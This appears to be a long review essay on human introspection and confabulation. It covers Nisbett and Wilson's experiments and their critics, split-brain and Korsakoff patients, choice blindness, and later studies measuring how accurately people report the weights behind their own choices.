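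Nisbett and Bellows calculated a factor's true effect on a rating by subtracting the average rating without the factor from the average rating with it. They then compared these effects with the participants' average reports and the observers' average predictions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions | Participants' reports compared with true effects |
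|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

The participants were right only about intelligence, and the observers did just as well on that judgement, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this because our culture has fairly clear ideas about what indicates intelligence, and much less clear ideas about what makes someone likeable. They inferred that both groups had used the same causal theories. They also proposed a new standard, that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song and colleagues apply a similar standard to language models.

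Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that the similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test, because matching answers can have different sources. This is a serious problem for the intelligence ratings, where accurate introspection and a good theory would produce the same answers. On the other judgements, the two groups made similar mistakes, which is harder to explain if only one group was guessing. However, each correlation compares just five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so the estimates are unstable.

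Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to the best evidence against their view. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can report, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they give to different factors in their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were reciting rules from their training, and suggested asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk uses. If that answer predicted the first broker's decisions as well as his self-report did, his self-report would be no evidence of introspection.

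### Averages and individuals

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistics. By averaging everyone's reports before comparing them with the average effects, they had tested whether people were right about people in general. If an applicant's looks strongly affected one participant, who said so, but hardly affected most of the others, averaging would hide her correct report.

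Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each participant's ratings with her own reports. According to *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's (1983) thesis on this debate, participants who said that an item had influenced them tended to have above-average ratings on that item. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

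"Clear" seems too strong. A participant who has just given an attractive applicant a high rating could infer that looks had swayed her, or she might have known for years that looks tend to sway her. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed observers who knew each participant's ratings and something about her tastes. But the reanalysis does weaken the original result, because comparing averages could not have detected this kind of self-knowledge, whatever its source.

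Critics also objected that each participant saw only one version of the portfolio. A woman who reads about the spilled coffee doesn't know how she would have rated the applicant without it. As MacCoun notes, even the researchers could find the effect only by comparing the two groups. Nisbett and Lee Ross later replied that people who see both versions can work out the effect by watching their ratings change. They added that "life itself has a between design", meaning that people normally meet a teacher who is either warm or cold, not both versions of the same teacher.

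That is a good defence of the experiment as a test of everyday explanations, but a weaker one of the conclusion about introspection. To know the effect of the coffee, the reader would have to know what she would have thought in a situation that never arose. She might be fully aware of everything that went through her mind as she read and still get this wrong.

Smith and Miller also argued that nothing could refute the view, since Nisbett and Wilson count wrong reports as evidence for it and explain right ones by saying that the participant's theory about the cause happened to be correct. The comparison with observers largely answers this objection, because participants who were consistently more accurate than well-matched observers would be evidence against the view.

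### What counts as a process?

Smith and Miller feared that Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between the products and the process of thinking would become circular, because researchers would call whatever people report correctly a product and whatever they get wrong a process. The psychologist Peter White pointed out in 1980 that every process divides into smaller ones. If the renter says she compared the kitchens and then the rents, each comparison is a step in her decision but also the result of more basic processes.

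White was still dissatisfied seven years later. In a passage quoted at length in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), he wrote that nobody had defined the distinction clearly, and that researchers couldn't assume that an accurate report came from introspection or that an inaccurate one didn't. In his view, the original proposal had been reduced to the simpler claim that knowing what went on in one's mind between a stimulus and a response doesn't much improve one's account of the cause. Tests of that claim had been inconclusive, and he thought refining them further would probably be pointless.

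Nisbett and Ross had meanwhile restated the question so that it no longer relied on the distinction. They asked whether a person knows that her response depended on a particular stimulus, however many steps lie between the two. Experimenters can test this, though the question is about causes, not the steps in between.

### Did position cause the choice?

In their review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) take up an objection that Smith and Miller first made to the stocking study. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings one at a time from left to right. If they preferred each pair that was no worse than the one before, they would have ended up choosing the last pair, because the pairs were identical. They would have been judging quality throughout, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who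 views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. We wouldn't say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that people carry over a habit of shopping around before they commit themselves. The rule makes the shoppers' denials about position much more reasonable, but it doesn't make their explanations correct. They were comparing quality, but the pairs were identical, so quality can't explain why they chose one over another. They chose it because of the rule for breaking ties, which they didn't mention.

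In *Degraded conditions*, a commentary on the review, the philosopher Louise Antony (2014) argues that the experiment practically invited people to confabulate. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Antony compares this with testing colour vision in dim light and concluding that people are terrible at judging colours. Introspection may work well when there is a reason to find, even if people fall back on theory when there isn't one. She admits that it would be hard to test introspection in good conditions, because the experimenters would have to know the person's real reason.

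Antony's explanation fits the stocking study better than the others, because the nightgowns differed from one another and the teacher's behaviour gave viewers good reasons to dislike him. Her account also leaves a practical problem, since the shoppers showed no sign of noticing that they had no reason to report. A listener therefore can't rely on people to say when introspection finds no reason.

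*Telling Just What We Know*, the article that distinguishes a decision process from its causes, also argues that interpreters of the stocking case confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. The shoppers explained their choice only after announcing it, so they might have noticed the comparison while making it and then forgotten it, or might never have consulted their memory. Nisbett and Wilson largely allow for this. They say experimenters would have to interrupt such a process as it happened, and coach people to pay attention, to show that people could *never* observe it. Their claim is about the answers people give seconds or minutes later, which is when most people get asked.

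### Better questions

Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of whether someone is aware of an influence. The questions should be about what drove the decision, come during it or as soon as possible afterwards, and give the person the same cues she had when deciding. Her answers also shouldn't depend on outside pressures, such as a wish to look sensible. The stocking study fails the first condition if the shoppers used the sequential rule, because the interviewers asked about position but never about comparing the pairs in order.

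In another commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. More careful questioning may also suggest an answer rather than reveal awareness, and Nisbett and Wilson mention a long dispute over which it does. Shanks and Newell concede in their reply to the commentators, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, that people may decide first and only then construct the knowledge they report. So if a shopper agreed, under better questioning, that she had compared the stockings in order, we still wouldn't know whether she remembered doing it or just found the suggestion plausible.

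### Later tests and Wilson's retreat

Later experiments have not found a general preference for items on the right. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* reports that people favour items at the edges of a row in some studies and avoid them in others. Maya Bar-Hillel attributes this inconsistency to differences between the kinds of choice involved.

Several psychologists repeated the comparison between self-reports and outside guesses with designs that could detect individual differences. MacCoun reviews the early results. In White's 1980 experiment, people rated how much they liked 32 fictitious people and said what had influenced them. Those who reported immediately after each judgement were more accurate on three of five traits than those who reported a week later. The difference vanished when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done. Wright and Rip asked 140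 high-school students and their parents to rank hypothetical colleges, then describe their own priorities and those of the rest of the family. People described their own priorities significantly more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives knew them well and had done the same task.

Other results favoured Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown had women record their moods every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's opinions about what affected their moods differed greatly from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the records, and were almost identical to outsiders' opinions. Wilson and two colleagues obtained similar results in 1982. MacCoun's own participants judged 32 people from lists of traits, some of them while thinking aloud or paying special attention. Their reports were significantly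 accurate, but thinking aloud, paying special attention and waiting a week before reporting made no significant difference to accuracy. If the participants had been drawing on memories of the process, one would expect the delay to make their reports less accurate, as it did in White's experiment.

A difference between the tasks may explain part of this conflict. Someone ranking colleges considers each attribute deliberately and can see it on the page. Someone judging how the weather affects her mood would have to notice how the two varied together over weeks, while many other things were changing too. Newell and Shanks nevertheless think that Wright and Rip's study and later ones clearly show that people have an advantage over observers in reporting on themselves, and that the claim of equality was far too strong.

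By May 2006, the 1977 article had 2,633 citations, but Johansson and colleagues found no research programme still continuing its experiments. They proposed to start again with "choice blindness", in which people explain choices they never made. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* reports that Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had been too far-reaching. He now attributed much of the moment-to-moment work of perception and behaviour to an "adaptive unconscious". He thought people can't observe this activity and, when asked about it, make up a plausible explanation without realising they are doing so.

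## Why do people give false reasons sincerely?

Neurologists had seen sincere but false accounts in patients with brain damage long before Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers about stockings. In *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, Hirstein writes that when a question touches on something such a patient has lost, the patient gives a false or irrelevant answer, as if to cover up the problem, instead of admitting it. He lists Korsakoff's syndrome, denial of paralysis, and the surgical division of the brain as the three conditions that most often have this effect.

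### Lost memories and paralysed limbs

Korsakoff's syndrome is a memory disorder that follows a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has spent a month in hospital might, when a doctor asks what he did last weekend, describe a fishing trip. The story will usually be coherent, and he may well have gone on such a trip years before. Patients with this syndrome tend to confabulate about episodes in their own lives rather than general facts, even when the right answer would be "I don't know". Some people with memory disorders also confabulate without being asked anything, and a few act on their false beliefs.

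Other patients deny that one side of their body is paralysed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reviews a study by Marcel and colleagues of how well such patients think they can perform tasks that need the paralysed limb. Patients with damage to the right half of the brain consistently overestimated their ability, much more than patients with damage to the left half. Only patients with damage to the right half still overestimated it just after trying the task and failing.

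A wish to avoid bad news doesn't seem to explain these patients' denial. If it did, denial would be just as common after damage to the left half of the brain, which paralyses the right side of the body and is hardly easier to bear. Marinsek and colleagues also describe a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. Researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which temporarily increases activity in the right half of the brain. She then recognised the arm as her own for up to two hours, even though the water can't have made the truth easier to bear.

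### A shovel for the snow

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga, who helped to begin the study of these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s, describes his best-known test in Scientific American (2002). It worked like this:

1. The experimenters showed one picture to each hemisphere. They could do this because whatever lies to the right of a person's gaze goes to the left hemisphere, and whatever lies to the left goes to the right hemisphere. The patient's left hemisphere received a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. With the corpus callosum cut, neither could pass its picture across.
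2. The patient then pointed to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel, which goes with snow.
3. The experimenters asked him why. In most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech, and his had no information about the snow. It did have the chicken's foot, and the sight of his left hand pointing to a shovel.
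4. According to Marinsek and colleagues, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

He gave the right reason for choosing the chicken and the wrong one for choosing the shovel, in one answer and with equal ease. Even the right reason need not have come from introspection, since anyone who had seen the claw would have given it.

Other patients gave similar answers. Corballis (2003), in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter*, reports that experimenters showed a bell tower to the right hemisphere of a patient, J.W., whose left hand then picked out a bell from four musical instruments. He said he must have heard a bell on his way to the laboratory. Another patient, P.S., could read with either hemisphere. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, report that when experimenters showed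 his right hemisphere the command "stand up", he stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

### The interpreter and its critics

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that constantly produces explanations for whatever the person does or encounters. Gazzaniga cites a guessing game as evidence. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20%, in random order. People look for a pattern and guess correctly only 68% of the time, the rate expected if they guessed "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). When the right hemisphere controls the response, the patient presses the top button every time, as rats tend to do, and is right 80% of the time. In memory tests, the left hemisphere also falsely recognises more scenes that would have fitted with the ones the patient saw.

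Marinsek and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, add a role for the right hemisphere. They think it detects conflicts with the evidence and rejects explanations that don't fit, while the left hemisphere mainly produces explanations. This would explain why people with right-sided brain damage still believe they can move a limb after failing to move it. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* suggests instead that the damage can disconnect patients from the interpreter. Disconnection would explain a patient's first wrong answer, but it explains less well why he repeats it after watching himself fail.

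Corballis proposes that the right hemisphere has an interpreter for vision, as well as the one in the left. The image on the retina is flat, and countless three-dimensional scenes could have produced it, so seeing also requires inference. The right hemisphere does some of this better than the left. For instance, it is much better at recognising a square whose edges are partly hidden behind a surface. If he is right, inventing reasons is one result of a very general tendency to go beyond the evidence.

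Other researchers question how completely the surgery separates the hemispheres. In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues point out that patients can accurately report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view, whether they respond in words or with either hand. When earlier patients said they had seen "nothing", they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. Nerve pathways deeper in the brain may carry some information between the hemispheres, or one hemisphere may pick up cues from tiny eye or face movements that the other starts. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports that one patient, whose surgeon left a small part of the corpus callosum intact, performed like people who had never had the operation.

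So experimenters have to check, for each patient and each kind of picture, that the speaking hemisphere lacks the information. But it is well established that patients often can't name pictures shown to the right hemisphere, and the explanation of the shovel depends only on that finding. The larger claim, that everyone has an interpreter that works this way, is less secure because much of the evidence comes from a small group of people with unusual brains.

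### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Healthy people can also give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

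After excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick, the researchers analysed 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at once. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then let anyone who reported suspicions pick out the photographs that might have been swapped. Even counting doubtful cases, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but they didn't notice more when the two faces were very different. The researchers call this failure to notice swaps *choice blindness*. A reader's comment on IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* cites a 2013 experiment in which interviewers greatly increased detection by first guiding people back to the moment of choice.

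Some of the explanations were certainly false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as her reason, though only the other woman had dark hair. Johansson and colleagues could therefore show that a particular person's stated reason couldn't have produced her choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could estimate an influence only by comparing groups. Other participants described the person they had originally chosen. One man, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. The researchers call this an unquestionable case of truthful report, which goes a little too far, because he may have remembered the smile correctly even if it didn't decide his choice.

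Most explanations, such as "nice eyes", could have applied to either face. Independent raters, who didn't know which choices were real, found explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real ones. The average certainty rating was 3.3 out of 5, which counts against Fiala and Nichols's later claim that confabulators typically lack confidence. Fiala and Nichols could reply that the raters judged how certain people sounded, not how certain they felt, but a listener can only go on how people sound.

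### Comparing the words

The raters might have missed subtle differences, so in 2006 Johansson and colleagues analysed the language itself. They collected 480 explanations from another 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the noticed swaps and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Half the participants answered without encouragement, in about 20 words on average. The experimenter nodded and asked the others what else they had thought of, to encourage them to talk for up to a minute.

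The researchers looked for signs of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", "I think", pauses and laughter. They counted the pronouns that help to distinguish lies from true statements, and measured whether people used simpler language when they had to make something up. They also used a computer method that compares texts by the meanings of their words. They found only two differences, both in the longer explanations:

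| Share of all words in the longer explanations | Real choices | Swapped choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7% | 3.7% |

Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers had more than thirty measures, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, we would expect one or two differences by chance. They admit that failing to find differences can't prove there are none. But the same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

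These results are good evidence that you can't tell whether an explanation is grounded from its wording or from how confidently someone gives it. They don't show that people also invent their reasons for choices nobody has tampered with. If two friends tell you in exactly the same words that a restaurant closes on Mondays, one may have checked while the other is guessing. Johansson and colleagues treat the idea that ordinary explanations contain a lot of confabulation as a hypothesis for further experiments.

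The transparency account offers one way both kinds of explanation could arise. When the experimenter asks a participant why she chose a face, the participant may look at the photograph in her hand and say what is attractive about it. She would be right about the face whether or not she had chosen it.

### Were the choices too trivial?

In a comment published with the 2006 article, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard accepted that people had confabulated but doubted that the result extended to ordinary life, because few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. Someone who receives the wrong photograph can conclude either that their action failed or that they meant to choose this face, and the second conclusion is easier when so little is at stake. Moore and Haggard wanted the experiment repeated with moral decisions. They also suspected that some people had noticed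 the swap but didn't like to tell the experimenter.

Johansson and colleagues replied that their results suggested only that people may sometimes confabulate about some decisions. They had also repeated the experiment in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then tried what they thought was the same one after the researchers had secretly switched the contents. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between spicy cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half. This makes it less likely that the effect occurs only in the laboratory, though the researchers conceded that it didn't answer the objection about moral decisions.

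They have a stronger answer to the suspicion that participants noticed the swaps but kept quiet out of politeness. In 2005, they asked participants who had reported nothing odd whether they would notice secret swaps in an experiment, and 84% said they would. Someone who had seen a swap and kept quiet would be unlikely to say that. Many were also astonished when they learned about the swaps.

Moore and Haggard also distinguish knowing that one is acting from knowing why. They cite a study in which surgeons stimulated a part of the brain involved in movement. A weak current gave patients an urge to make a particular movement, and a stronger one made them perform it. The urge therefore seems to come from the brain's preparation for the movement, rather than being invented afterwards. Moore and Haggard think that people don't experience their reasons in this way, and explain their own acts much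 as they would explain why lightning brought down a tree.

The distinction is useful, but people can be wrong about their actions too. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), which Moore co-wrote with two of the choice-blindness researchers, people who reached an outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected that outcome with very high confidence, and this changed their later preferences.

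### What makes people confabulate?

Researchers have suggested that people confabulate to fill gaps in what they know, to protect their self-image, because they rely on general theories about causes, or simply because someone has asked them for a reason.

The idea that people fill gaps fits Korsakoff's syndrome and the shovel case well, since in both the patient lacks the information he needs. It fits choice blindness less well. The person who has forgotten which face she chose has a gap in her memory, but she doesn't seem to notice it, and she can find plenty to talk about in the photograph in front of her. The idea also doesn't explain why a patient fills a gap with a chicken shed rather than something else.

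LeDoux and colleagues say that researchers used the theory of cognitive dissonance to explain the patient who stood up. On this account, he was stressed to find that his body had done something he hadn't started, and giving a reason relieved the stress. But they also report that such patients routinely accepted these events calmly, which we wouldn't expect of people under stress. A wish to look good doesn't explain his answer either, since there is nothing flattering about needing to stretch. People may still like to see themselves as acting for reasons, but that would only explain why they give some reason, not which one they give.

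People's theories about what causes behaviour explain the content of their false reasons much better. People use shovels to clean sheds, stand up to stretch, and often find faces attractive because of the eyes. On this point, the interpreter hypothesis is close to Nisbett and Wilson's proposal, but it adds a location in the brain. However, a person can usually tell when he is guessing why his neighbour did something, and these theories alone don't explain why he can't tell when he is guessing about himself.

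The request for a reason matters too, because "Why did you choose her?" presupposes that the person did choose her, and few people would have mentioned dark hair if nobody had asked. But some patients with memory disorders confabulate without being asked, and people who are asked don't always invent a reason. Moore and Haggard describe a patient with frontal brain damage who peeled and ate an apple the examiners had left on a desk. When they asked him why, he eventually said, "Because it is here". Moore and Haggard offer his answer as an example of rationalising after the fact, but it seems close to the truth, since people with his condition act on objects simply because they see them.

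In most of these cases, then, people probably answer because they were asked, and base their answer on their theories about causes. They believe it because nothing they know contradicts it. The man who pointed to the shovel could see a chicken and knew that sheds need cleaning, and he had no memory of seeing snow that might have made him hesitate.

### Trusting one's own introspection

People who learn about these experiments may still feel that the findings don't apply to their own reasons. The psychologist Emily Pronin uses the term *introspection illusion* for people's tendency to treat their own introspections as sound evidence about themselves while giving little weight to other people's. She thinks it contributes to the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to believe that one is less biased than others.

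The encyclopedia article on the illusion describes experiments in which Pronin and Matthew Kugler had people make judgements that showed common biases, such as rating themselves above others on desirable qualities. The researchers then explained the bias and asked participants whether it might have affected them. Participants thought it had affected them less than it had affected the others. They judged others by their behaviour, but to judge themselves they searched their own thoughts for a biased motive and didn't find one.

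This difference might be reasonable if it arose only because people can't observe one another's thoughts. So Pronin and Kugler recorded people saying whatever came into their heads as they considered whether they had been biased, and played the recordings to observers. The speakers persuaded themselves that they probably weren't biased, but the observers' opinions hardly changed.

A speaker still has some reason to trust his own account more than an observer does, because he knows whether he is being honest and whether he has left anything out. But that knowledge is of little use on this question. The students who watched the cold teacher experienced his accent as irritating and didn't experience their dislike of him as a bias. However carefully they searched their thoughts, they would have found only the irritation. People judged their own biases more realistically when experimenters told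 them not to rely on introspection.

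## When are people right about why they chose?

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, a person should be able to accurately report the parts of a decision that held her attention if someone asks her soon enough. A bias may never have entered her thoughts, so she may not find it by searching them.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon give the example of multiplying 17 by 45 mentally, which requires a person to keep several numbers in mind, such as 315, the product of 7 and 45. While she is attending to 315, it is in her short-term memory and she can say it aloud. When she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so there is no intermediate step to report. Ericsson and Simon expect people to be able to report steps that last a second or two, but not the faster processes within them.

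Experiments where people spoke as they worked give good support for the idea that people's accounts can match what they do. In one card-sorting study, people stated a rule and then placed a card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. This consistency is impressive, although people may have followed a rule partly because they had just announced it.

The theory also suggests a different reading of Maier's two-cord experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the swinging cord. The people who didn't mention it said the idea had come to them all at once. Ericsson and Simon think the hint may have led these people to the solution so quickly that the hint was gone from short-term memory before they could report it.

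Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the validity of people's reports of their own thoughts. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: anagrams, choices between two gambles, visual patterns to complete, and mental sums of three three-digit numbers. On each kind of problem, some students worked silently, some thought aloud, and others worked silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards.

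Even this short delay affected what students reported. Those who had only their own answers to remind them reported fewer thoughts than those who had thought aloud, from 25% fewer for the sums to 74% fewer for the visual patterns. Students who could still see the sum reported more thoughts, 13.3 per problem compared with 10.1 for those who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that these students were partly reconstructing the calculation from the numbers in front of them, but can't be certain, because people who think aloud may leave things out too.

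Thinking aloud also changed how well the students did, raising the share of correct choices between gambles by 20 percentage points and lowering the share of correct sums by 14. Ericsson and Simon's theory could account for the drop in correct sums, because the sums already put a heavy load on short-term memory, but it gave no reason to expect a change in the gambles. So a report made during a task may accurately describe a process that the reporting has altered. Russo and colleagues recommend always comparing people who think aloud with a silent group, instead of relying on the theory to predict when thinking aloud won't affect performance.

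### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people choose in silence and questioning them afterwards. Their participants, a nationally representative sample of American adults, made 100 choices between two rental homes. A table described each home on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table.

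They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to so much that it alone had settled their choices, on a scale with 100 points. They also said which way each attribute had counted, and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. One group all saw the same pairs of homes, while each person in a second group saw a different set. A third group chose between real films that differed in things like plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

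To check the reports, Morris and colleagues estimated each person's decision weights from her choices. The fullest version of their model is the adding-up method, in which a home's value is the sum of its weighted scores. Scores run from 0 to 1 and weights from −1 to 1. Suppose a renter's weight is 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, and she ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.8:

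Value of A = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

Value of B = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.535

People don't always choose the option they value more, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

β represents how consistently she follows her own values. If β is 5, she will choose home A about 71% of the time. The fitting software finds the weights and the β that best account for her 100 choices. If she kept choosing homes like B, it would lower its estimate of the weight she gives to size.

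The three shortcuts simplify this sum. A person can use only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. The shortcuts, their possible combinations and the full sum make six methods. Morris and colleagues calculated how probable it was that each person used each method, then averaged the weights from all six, counting the more probable methods more heavily. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers, the estimated weights almost perfectly matched those that had generated the choices.

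Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full method, but only 40% of the real participants seem to have done so. The researchers may have marked some accurate reports as wrong by comparing them with the wrong model.

### How accurate were the reports?

Morris and colleagues scored each person by the correlation between her nine reported weights and the nine weights estimated from her choices. An individual's score is rough because it uses only nine pairs of numbers, but the averages are more informative.

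| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, counting only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who correctly identified their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

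People reported their weights much more accurately than specialists expected. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. The highest forecast, made by three of them, was 0.80. The scientists were much better at predicting how often people would identify their method, and their average forecast of 36% was almost exactly right. People identified their method more often than the one time in six expected by chance, but most got at least one shortcut wrong. For example, a renter may know that the kitchen mattered more to her than the traffic but be wrong about how she combined them.

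Accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that would predict it, including reasoning ability, attention and people's ratings of how reflective and insightful they were, but found none. So a person's belief that she understands herself well is little help in deciding whether to trust her account.

### The same choices through someone else's eyes

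Accurate reports could still come from watching one's own choices or from general beliefs about what people want in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and paired each with one of the original choosers. The observer saw the same 100 pairs, learned what the chooser had picked, and pressed the same button, then answered the same questions about the chooser at the end. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

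This is close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers, except that these observers could also learn from the chooser's behaviour. The observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. But the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers were also more likely to identify the correct method.

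So the choosers knew something that the observers didn't. That information may still have been present in their behaviour, since the software estimated the weights from behaviour alone. The observers may have struggled to extract nine weights from a long series of choices, which is hard without a computer. The result shows that people have privileged access compared with an attentive human observer, but some other outside method might still match them.

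### What else could explain the advantage?

Easy cases explain little of the result. About half of the participants who chose between homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it, but excluding them lowers the correlations only slightly. The advantage over observers is also larger in the film study, where only 15% of participants used one attribute.

The table of attributes is a more serious limitation. It listed nine things that could matter and stayed in view during every choice. People at a real viewing don't get such a table, and this one had no row for the fresh bread the renter smelled. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit influences.

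They had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that questions would follow. Most people don't choose a flat with this instruction in mind, so the results are better evidence of what people *can* know about their choices than of what they usually notice. The instruction doesn't make the reports any less introspective, and may even have encouraged introspection.

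The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that people draw on stored self-knowledge, such as a lifelong hatred of small homes, which an observer wouldn't know about. Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains everything. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Choosing from a table of attributes is unlike most choices people have made before, so old memories and beliefs should be harder to apply. Observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age.

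None of these arguments is very strong. A person can know that she hates small homes after living in only one, and she can apply that knowledge to a table that lists each home's size. People of the same age and background can also have very different tastes. Morris and colleagues concede this and suggest a better test, which is to change how someone chooses in a way she couldn't predict and see whether her report changes too. Researchers have since done this with language models, whose weights they can alter by fine-tuning.

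*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* describes five experiments in which 2,191 participants said how much they wanted various outcomes and then made choices that revealed their preferences. Their reports matched the choices better than observers' inferences did. In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted how much participants cared about others, and the reports changed accordingly. Someone reciting a fixed belief about her own generosity would not have shown this change. Participants might still have inferred the change from their new choices, however, so the result is stronger evidence against reliance on old beliefs than against inference.

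In the same experiments, people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. Few people have a moral standard for how much a kitchen should matter, so the renter has less reason to distort her answer about the flat than her answer about a donation.

### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a shorter test called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. In its first version, people chose fourteen times among three homes that varied on six attributes, then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much they thought each had counted.

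A statistical model estimates how much each person values every level of an attribute, such as a short or a long commute. The attribute's weight is the gap in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of the gaps for all six attributes. If the gap for commuting is 4 and the six gaps add up to 16, commuting has a weight of 25%.

Reported and estimated weights correlated at about 0.5, and the result was similar when people chose jobs, colleges or romantic partners. For songs, the correlation was 0.39. These figures measure something different from those for homes in Morris and colleagues' studies, which look much better. Morris and colleagues tested whether a person's report put the attributes in the right order for her. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who reported caring about it most were the ones whose choices depended on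 it most.

A general theory of what buyers want can't produce this second kind of correlation. If everyone simply assumed that commuting matters more than plot size, they would all give similar answers, which wouldn't show who cared most about commuting. The correlation of 0.5 therefore reflects people's knowledge of how they differ from others, though that knowledge could be an old belief about their own tastes.

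This score is also closer to the best possible score than it seems. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights required, and even they scored only 0.59 to 0.65, because fourteen choices are too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely.

The first group came back a day or two later and made fourteen new choices. The weights people had reported predicted 81.5% of these, almost as many as the 83.6% predicted by the weights estimated from their earlier choices. Guessing would be expected to predict 33%. For both predictions, the researchers used the choices themselves to work out which levels of an attribute a person preferred, which probably made the predictions more accurate.

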